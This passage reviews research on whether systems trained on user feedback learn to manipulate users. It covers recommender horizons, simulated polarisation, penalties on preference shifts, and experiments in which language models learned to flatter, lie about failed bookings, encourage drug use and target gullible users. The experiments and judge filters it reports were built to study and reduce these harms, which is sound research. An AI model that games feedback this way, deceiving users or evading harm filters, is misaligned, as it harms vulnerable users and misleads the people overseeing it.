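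The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include later losses that a shorter one leaves out. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A misleading headline earns an immediate click but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the rewards she gives afterwards. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait whenever she still trusts its recommendations. With a longer horizon, it recommends ordinary news, because her disillusionment would reduce later rewards by more than the click adds. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

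If training treats each user's history as an episode with a fixed end, the best policy is to recommend news until the final step and then clickbait, because nothing after that step counts. A sixty-day cut-off could therefore leave some incentive to exploit users in the last few days, even if sixty days is long enough to discourage it earlier. If the system instead optimizes over the same number of future steps at every point, there is no final step to exploit.

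In the spreadsheet example, an incentive appeared and then disappeared as the horizon grew, because users left. The same can happen when the gains from influence wear off. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice only at horizons from 6 to 15. In another example, influence is better at every odd horizon and inaction is better at every even one. That pattern is unlikely in practice, but it rules out a general rule that longer horizons are safer or more dangerous.

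A real system can also influence users in many ways, each rewarded over its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose developer lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait. This works, but the system can then gain by encouraging addiction, which took too long to increase its reward under the shorter horizon.

### Short horizons or long ones

Researchers have given opposite advice on how long the training horizon should be. Carroll and colleagues cite Krueger and colleagues (2020) and their own earlier work on manipulation as arguing for short-sighted systems. They also cite examples by Everitt, Farquhar and others in which even a one-step horizon rewards influence. Chen (2019), which they cite too, suggests that lengthening the horizon can remove some incentives.

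*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", makes a more recent case for short horizons. It proposes training a system only on near-term reward, with an overseer's approval of each step supplying the foresight. According to the paper, choosing the horizon's length means trading performance against safety, and even a short horizon does not guarantee safety. A short-sighted system can still arrive at a harmful long-term strategy by chance if that strategy also looks good in the short term. An assistant rewarded only for tonight's thumbs-up could make the café owner dependent in this way.

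*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, argues for measuring outcomes over long periods instead of relying on substitutes such as engagement. But it warns that as horizons grow, feedback becomes sparser and noisier, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. A developer who only lengthens the horizon may therefore end up with a long-term measure of engagement.

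Both sides are right about different cases. A longer horizon helps when influencing users raises the reward immediately but the harm lowers it later, as with clickbait or a chatbot that pressures people to stay when they say goodbye and so drives them to quit. When influence takes time to raise the reward and the harm never lowers it, a shorter horizon helps. This is the case for dependence when the reward is based on return visits, because people who lose skills don't visit less and may visit more. If the reward included how well people manage alone, a longer horizon would make it more likely that lost skill lowers the reward during training.

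Harm may take a long time to appear, even when the reward measures it. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a more capable AI tends to prolong the period in which delegation looks beneficial before the learner's results get worse. A training horizon long enough to reveal the harm from one AI system might therefore be too short for a more capable successor.

Short horizons also protect people less when the system gives up no reward by creating dependence. In the café owner's case, both policies earned the same for the first five Sundays. A cut-off at five Sundays removes the incentive, and a cut-off at six restores it. A low discount factor only makes the incentive smaller. Doing her accounts earns about 5.9 more than teaching her at γ = 0.9, and about 0.02 more at γ = 0.4. Oberman's threshold also falls to zero when c is zero. The system might fail to learn from such a small difference because so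 much else affects her visits, but the incentive would remain.

Developers could also limit a system's influence directly, whatever the horizon. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the DR-MDP and proposes limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences, in total over a period, from where a baseline policy would have left them. A limit on the total could catch slow changes that look harmless at each step, but it would miss an assistant that leaves the café owner's preferences alone while her skill declines. The paper also distinguishes immediate wants from goals, identity and values. A year of clicks still mostly reflects immediate wants, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself make the reward reflect anything deeper.

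All these models follow one user at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) instead models a population whose values change, partly through connections between people. These connections matter for the inaction baseline because a café owner who never uses AI may still change her mind about bookkeeping when every other owner she knows has stopped doing it.

Whether the third premise holds today depends on the product. Spotify's sixty-day horizon is longer than the four weeks in which people grew more attached to relationship-seeking chatbots, so a companion app trained over a similar period could receive some of the reward from making users attached. Standard training of language models on human feedback scores one reply at a time, which Carroll and colleagues interpret as a horizon of a single step. That is long enough to reward flattery, but too short to reward a reply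 for bringing someone back next month. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would learn from months or years with the same person, which is long enough for training to reward dependence. A system that looks only one step ahead may also be maximising a forecast of how often the user will return, so its real horizon can be longer than the stated one.

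## Experiments with recommender systems

The fourth premise is that training finds the strategies that would increase reward if the first three premises hold. Researchers first studied this in recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or articles a person sees. Most of this work concerns political opinions, not dependence.

Before the experiments began, *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) argued that a social media feed could learn by trial and error to manipulate its users, even if its operator never intended it. The paper compares this to a bar owner who hands out salted snacks to make customers thirsty. In one of its examples, a feed that advertises a dating site encourages some members of a social group to talk in ways that exclude others, because lonely people respond better to the advertisements. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer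 scientist Stuart Russell similarly claimed that algorithms trained on clicks change people's preferences to make them more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) analysed the statistics of how a platform can make its forecasts more accurate by pushing people towards the behaviour it has forecast. In their most extreme example, a platform predicts which users of a stress-reduction app are at high risk, and could make the prediction come true by making those users more stressed.

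### How opinions become a means to reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) made the worry precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing affects another, and a dashed arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

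In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the state S₁ is a record of the user's recent clicks. The recommender uses this record to pick an article, A₁. The record and the article affect the next state, S₂, which shows whether the user clicked, and the reward R₁ depends on the change from S₁ to S₂. The recommender's choice can therefore affect the reward only through the record of clicks, as the designer intended.

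But the next click also depends on things the record leaves out. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle, θ, for the opinions and interests that the record doesn't show, with an arrow from θ₁ to S₂. It also needs an arrow from A₁ to θ₂, because what people read can change their interests.

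These arrows create a new route:

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

The first article changes the user's opinions, her new opinions affect whether she clicks on the second article, and that click brings reward. In the theory of these diagrams, a variable on a path from a decision to a reward has an "instrumental control incentive". The path shows only that the system could raise its reward by influencing her opinions. Influencing them raises the reward only if some opinions lead to more clicks than others, which is the second premise again.

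Kasirzadeh and Evans then define user tampering as learnable if the system can increase its reward by influencing θ. A system exploits user tampering if its learned policy makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The earlier test for cultivated dependence changed the reward, but this one changes how users respond to recommendations, which a researcher can do only in a simulation.

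### A recommender that polarises simulated users

In the simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Each of the five simulated users has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others.

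Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the probability can't rise above 75 per cent. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrist users don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans simplified this rule from a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

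An example with an invented factor shows how polarising users could increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.05. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks. Twelve right-wing articles followed by eighteen left-wing ones would get about 14.1, with only 1.2 of those clicks coming from the right-wing articles.

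Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning. This algorithm estimates the return from each action in each state, updates the estimate after every step, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The state contained only the number of articles from each source so far and the number of clicks on them. The discount factor was 0.999, so all 30 articles counted almost equally.

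With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles to users who were now more polarised. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the centrist user, it chose articles that suited his initial preferences. The same phases appeared with simulated users who had not been part of the training.

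A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs converged on the polarising policy even though a safer one earned about as much. The similar rewards also suggest that a designer could have ruled out the polarising policy without losing much reward.

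The experiment provides limited evidence for the fourth premise. Kasirzadeh and Evans used plain Q-learning because, unlike the neural-network version common in industry, it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network version might have settled on a harmless policy even if a polarising one produced more reward. The result mainly shows that polarising users increased reward under the simulation's rules, and that an algorithm can discover this from clicks alone, without explicitly representing users' opinions. A commercial recommender has far more items to choose from and cannot replay the same user's history thousands of times. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is highly abstract and suggest repeating the experiment with the neural-network version.

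### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

User tampering resembles reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that scores it. Researchers had already proposed fixes for reward tampering, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the two problems have different causes. When a recommender polarises a user, it changes the user, who is part of its environment, while the scoring rule "1 for each click" stays the same.

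Most of the fixes examined assume that a hidden quantity does not directly affect what the system observes next. In recommendation, that quantity is the user's opinions, which affect every click. A designer could satisfy the assumption only by removing all trace of past clicks from the state, but the recommender could then no longer learn which recommendations work.

The designer can avoid this assumption by first estimating the user's preferences, then rewarding each recommendation according to the engagement those preferences predict, regardless of what she actually does. Like scoring by initial preferences, this can cause lock-in, because the recommender would keep serving her old interests even if she became interested in politics for reasons of her own. To prevent lock-in, the designer needs to know how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence.

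### Estimating how a recommender will change people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to forecast such changes from records that platforms already keep, which show the items on each list and the one the user chose. They represent her preferences by a list of numbers u and each item by a list x. Her engagement with an item is uᵀx, the sum of the products of matching numbers, which is high when the item suits her. They also assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices:

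P(she chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × e^(β uᵀx)

The larger β is, the more consistently she chooses what she likes best.

A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from her history. The choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong. The logs don't record her preferences directly, so the network learns about them only from her choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers take a list it proposes, draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.

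Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. They represented preferences as directions on a circle, and nearly all users started near 130 degrees. At each step, users moved towards preferences that would be more convenient given what they expected to see, but still gave weight to what they currently liked. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting others towards those preferences. The network's estimates were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how the users changed, even when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate choice rule.

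### Penalising the change

Carroll and colleagues then scored each policy in three ways, always on the items that users chose under that policy. The first score uses the preferences that the policy itself induced, as ordinary engagement does. The second uses the users' initial preferences. The third uses their "natural" preferences, those they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The random recommender is a rough substitute for the inaction baseline.

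To penalise influence, they trained a policy on the sum of the three scores, with equal weights. Items that appeal to a user only because the system has changed her then earn less than items she would have liked anyway. When training and scoring both used exact knowledge of how the users changed, the average totals were:

| Policy | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
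|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy without a penalty earned the most engagement, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The short-sighted policy also changed its users, though less, so a short horizon did not remove the problem.

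A real developer would have to rely on the network's forecasts. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term policies on choices simulated by the network, the true scores by initial preferences were 5.61 with the penalty and −1.24 without it. A developer could also have used the forecasts to rank the policies correctly, but might have underestimated how bad the worse one was. For the unpenalised long-term policy in the table, the network predicted a score of 1.28 by initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08.

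Neither standard is ideal. Carroll and colleagues do not want a system that keeps people's preferences fixed, and a random recommender still influences what people see. They combine the two as a cautious compromise, and accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage changes that would have benefited the user.

### Were the simulated users too easy to change?

The main objection to both studies is that the researchers built their users to be changeable. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead a system trained by reinforcement learning to do so. A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), raises a related doubt about Russell's claim: people may be so hard to change that any gain from making them more predictable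 is too small to detect amid the noise, or smaller than the gain from showing them what they already like. The post also notes that someone who discovers a new channel may watch many more of its videos without any change in her underlying preferences.

The simulations can still show what training would do if people could be changed in profitable ways. The method of Carroll and colleagues also uses people's choices to learn how they change, so a platform could apply it to real logs instead of writing the rule by hand. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) takes another approach, basing simulated users on well-established findings such as the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after repeated contact with them.

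Later simulations have used more detailed users or asked different questions. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), studied deliberate manipulation by directly rewarding recommenders for shifting simulated users' beliefs. Sparr says the work does not show that such manipulation is happening now. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to play 50 film viewers who received only action and horror recommendations. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated viewers tended to rate those genres higher. This matches the mere exposure effect, but the language models may just be reproducing descriptions of human behavior in their training data.

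*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a learned model of users that could be used to train recommenders, and tests policies over ten rounds of simulated engagement. Such models could make the fourth premise more plausible, because simulated users let a recommender try thousands of strategies that no company would test on its customers. But the recommender may also learn strategies that exploit errors in the model and would fail with real people.

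The polarisation rule in the Q-learning simulation now looks doubtful. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have found little evidence that opposing views push people further away, and that exposure to them has sometimes reduced hostility between parties. A recommender that followed the three-phase policy with real users might therefore lose clicks in the second phase and never recover them.

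### Opinions on real platforms

Field experiments can test whether changing a feed changes people, although they usually cannot show why an algorithm chose a particular feed. Several large studies found little or no effect on polarisation. Reducing the like-minded or reshared content that people saw on Facebook and Instagram made no difference, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found little effect in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a YouTube-like site. But participants in those four experiments watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments could not detect slow changes.

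Other experiments did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users. For a week, some people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and others saw more. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them feel 2.5 points colder.

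User tampering increases a recommender's reward only if users engage more once their opinions have changed, and there is little sign that they do. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, most of them designed to reduce polarisation, in a six-month trial with 9,386 people. Together, the new rankings lowered polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If polarised users reliably spent more time on the platforms, use should have fallen on all three, although the change in opinions may have been too small for such a link to show.

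An algorithm can also have effects that remain after someone stops using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. It did not affect party loyalty or hostility between parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the conservative activist accounts that people began to follow because of the algorithm and kept following after it was switched off.

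Switching off a feed may not undo the effects it has already had, which makes the Facebook and Instagram results harder to interpret. Studies that measure dependence by taking an AI system away have the same problem.

Audits of what algorithms show people have had mixed results. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostile political posts compared with a chronological feed, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. By contrast, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) describes an audit in which following YouTube's recommendations at random led to less radical content than users typically chose for themselves. Either result could occur without a change in users' preferences, because a platform can also mistake impulsive use for enjoyment.

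*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows how a live recommender learns from a change in what people see. A short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep, boosting them between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

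Luo and colleagues conclude that many users already liked celebrity content but had rarely seen it, so the algorithm had too little data to detect their interest until the campaign supplied it. The algorithm then recommended more celebrity content. If they are right, it discovered the preference rather than creating it. The experiment is mixed evidence for the fourth premise. It shows that a deployed recommender can miss a profitable strategy it seldom tries, but can also adopt one quickly after an accidental trial, even when the people running the trial wanted the opposite result.

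### From changed opinions to dependence

The causal influence diagram applies to dependence with little change. For the café owner, θ would include her bookkeeping skill. The assistant's reply affects her skill, her skill affects whether she opens the app next Sunday, and opening the app brings reward. The fixes for reward tampering also have the same difficulty here, because her visits partly reflect her skill, and an assistant with no information about how she responded would have little to learn from.

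The penalty on changed preferences is less useful. Like Kanwal and Tran's limit on preference change, it would not cover a loss of skill that left her preferences unchanged. The estimation method would not reveal the loss either, because it infers what people want from what they choose, and a developer cannot tell from logs of her choices how well she could manage alone. The developer could penalise the loss only by measuring her unaided performance.

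An assistant might learn to make users dependent more easily than the recommender in the Q-learning simulation learned to polarise them. The recommender had to keep showing people articles they disliked before the strategy raised its reward. An assistant loses no reward by doing the café owner's accounts on the first Sunday, so it would probably do them often, because she asked. Training would then only have to pick up that owners who did not learn to do their own accounts kept coming back. But that signal is slow and noisy, while the simulated recommender got all its feedback within 30 articles.

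Small effects on political attitudes are also weak evidence about skills or habits, which may be easier to change than party loyalty. People kept following accounts they had found through X's algorithm, and late-night viewing stayed higher after the sleep campaign. These lasting changes in behaviour are the results closest to dependence, but neither study measured whether people became less able to do without the platform. The recommender systems could also only choose among existing items, whereas a language model writes its own replies and can vary how much it explains to each user.

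## Experiments with language models trained on user feedback

Language models allow a more direct test of the fourth premise, because researchers can train one on users' feedback and then read what it writes to different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' ratings. The models learned to lie, flatter and encourage self-destructive behaviour where this raised their ratings. The researchers call this feedback gaming, which means obtaining good feedback by harmful means. A user is gameable if such means work on her.

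### Training on simulated ratings

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Another language model has written their problems and opening messages.
2. A further language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
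3. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs down. They ignore the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

New users then talk to the updated model, and the loop continues until ratings stop rising. KTO suits this loop because real users rate one reply at a time with a thumbs up or down, whereas standard training on human feedback needs people to compare two replies to the same message. The loop includes no deliberate search for new strategies, so a behaviour can spread only if the model produces it, or something close to it, by chance.

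Williams and colleagues used four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
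| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to take a risk, such as skipping medication | To play down the danger so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Asks a leading political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every case, except in some of its advice on actions. Within a few rounds of training, it began giving harmful replies, which then became more extreme. When a simulated chef who was nervous about a food critic's visit asked whether to take a little heroin, the trained model called it a great idea. It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much.

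The researchers designed each setting to give the model an incentive to behave harmfully. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action tended to enjoy it and rate later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, and say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour could emerge, not how often it would. But the result doesn't seem to depend on one algorithm or model. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. KTO also gave similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

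The advice setting comes closest to showing a model cultivate dependence in its users. In therapy talk and politics, the model was rewarded for pleasing users as they already were. In the advice setting, its first reply could change what the user did, and the consequences affected the user's next rating. The model therefore learned to change users' behaviour to earn a later reward, although the delay was only one message.

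### When only 2 per cent of users are gameable

Most real people would presumably not give positive feedback to a therapist who recommended heroin, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of the therapy users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else well.

A hypothetical example shows how a few gameable users can be enough to make targeting them the most rewarded strategy. Suppose gameable users rate a harmful reply 9 and an honest one 4, while everyone else rates the harmful reply 2 and the honest one 8. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, honest replies to everyone average 7.92 and harmful replies to everyone average 2.14. Giving harmful replies only to the gameable users and honest ones to the rest averages 8.02. That is only 0.1 points higher than honest replies to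 everyone, so a developer who watched average ratings would barely notice the change.

The model has to be able to tell the two groups apart, so in the main experiment it received notes on each user's character. For the notes on gameable users, the researchers asked for traits implying that the patient was "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist". The notes on the others described independent people. The researchers had written this dependence into the users beforehand, so training did not create it. But the model learned to treat users worse if they already relied on it too much, which would be a serious problem even if training never made users more dependent.

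The first version of the paper, which Williams and colleagues released in 2024, states that training "will" learn to target such users. The conference version says that it "can", and adds that this depends partly on how easy they are to identify. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the cues varied:

- When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others blue, the model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes called people gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.
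- When only small differences in the opening message gave users away, the model struggled to separate them in one exchange but managed it in two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to find out by talking to them. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. The notes on one simulated user, a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine, described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. The model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then advised him to take the drug.

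That is weak evidence of a plan to cultivate dependence, although it sounds like one. The therapy reward covered a single reply, so the man's return could not have increased it. The instructions also pressed the model to keep examining the reasons for its goals, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning induced by reinforcement learning.

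### Safety data, judges and standard tests

The researchers tried two countermeasures. First, they mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass wondered whether subtitles would be tiring, the model said they could be and suggested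 she try a shorter film first. The judge missed many such replies, although its instructions included a warning that users could not see the errors.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the models still became harmful, apparently by learning from the borderline cases that remained. Such a filter would work even less well against practical dependence, because a judge would have no reason to reject a conversation in which an assistant does the café owner's accounts.

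Williams and colleagues then ran three standard tests, in which a higher score is worse:

| Model | Changes its answers to suit the user | Changes its feedback to suit the user | Writes toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

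When every user was gameable, the tests detected a difference, as two of the three scores rose. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. The model trained with added safety data scored better than the original, although it still encouraged therapy users to harm themselves. The tests use quiz questions, requests for comments on poems or arguments, and half-finished sentences. None of these contains the cues the model had learned to respond to, so a developer would have to test it on conversations like those in training to detect the behaviour.

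### Horizons of up to ten steps

In all these experiments the reward covered one or two replies. Williams and colleagues also trained on horizons of up to ten steps in exploratory runs. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. They mention this result only briefly, but it is the study's most relevant result for long-term outcomes.

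They attribute this to the training method not being good enough at optimising over many steps, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. Another possibility is that a patient strategy had little to add, because these simulated users already gave high ratings to immediate flattery. The runs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The experiments also provide little evidence about dependence. Each step is one reply and ten steps make up one conversation, so the simulated users could not lose a skill or drift away from a friend between sessions. The paper describes the reward for a longer conversation as the sum of its ratings in one place and as their average in another. If it was the average, keeping a user talking would not in itself have increased the reward. The result therefore neither shows that long horizons are safe nor supports the claim that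 they teach models to create dependence.

### Newer methods for training over many turns

Part of the difficulty is common to training on long interactions. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) identifies credit assignment as the central challenge there, because training can't easily link rare, late feedback to the action that caused it.

Some training methods do take later rewards into account. *UserRL* (2025) gives a model a reward at each turn of a conversation with a simulated user, and in one version each turn also receives discounted credit for later rewards. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that such training extends what agents can do. The gains come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from mistakes, rather than from consistently better individual steps, and they may shrink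 or reverse when the agent has fewer turns.

The instability that Williams and colleagues encountered is therefore no longer a good reason to expect long-horizon training to fail in general. But completing a long task is easier to reward than a change in a person, because the task has a recognisable end and the agent can retry it from the same starting point. An agent helping a café owner can't start again with her at the skill level she had last January.

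A badly chosen reward can also make training collapse before the model learns any subtle strategy. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to examine long videos over several turns, and tried adding a reward of 0.2 for each turn to encourage more thorough reasoning. The model stopped reasoning and wrote just enough valid output to prompt the next turn. The experiment involved no users, but a chatbot rewarded for every message might similarly learn to pad its conversations long before it learned anything about its users' habits.

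Simulated users remove the months-long wait for feedback, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports growing interest in training on them. As with recommenders, though, models may learn to exploit errors in the simulation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared agents trained with a predictable simulated user to agents trained with one whose answers varied more. Those trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training but did worse on a separate test, because they had learned to exploit the simulator.

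A different approach is to simulate how chatbots affect people over time, without training the chatbot on the results. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulates a class whose students quarrel, make up and consult either their friends or an AI. The paper uses simulation because it is hard to observe many real users for long enough. The simulation could help test the first premise if its students behaved realistically, but testing the fourth requires a model that learns from what happens to them.

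### "Love" reactions at Meta

Real users avoid the problem of exploitable simulators. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's AI assistant to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team therefore trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which replies would, and used its prediction as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions in live use, each on at least a million messages from users:

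| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase is from 1 heart per thousand replies to about 1.28. Replies became more cheerful, but the helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one.

The farewells were a form of feedback gaming. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

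Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who left them were more likely to be active in the second week after they first used the assistant, after allowing for how much they used it on the first day. But training on Love reactions produced a model that cut conversations short, which is unlikely to increase use. Love reactions could therefore predict which users will return even if training a model to earn more of them doesn't bring users back. The live test measured Love reactions but not return visits, so it can't show whether the training made users more or less likely to return.

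The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotional dependence is most plausible. Han and colleagues name retention as a possible future reward, but warn that it is much harder to predict than heart reactions because it takes so long to observe and may have little to do with any particular reply. The credit assignment problem therefore also arises in a commercial product.

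### Engaging characters on Instagram and WhatsApp

A second Meta project openly aimed to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then improved the last reply in a fixed conversation, so its horizon was a single reply. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement in week-long tests with real users.

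The team also built models to predict users' own actions, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving a thumbs up. They judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward because users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and seldom gave one for a clarifying question. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, best known from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. They used the predictions only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

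Even the annotators' preferences could mislead. For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for any successful version, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent in live use. The team afterwards treated any rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

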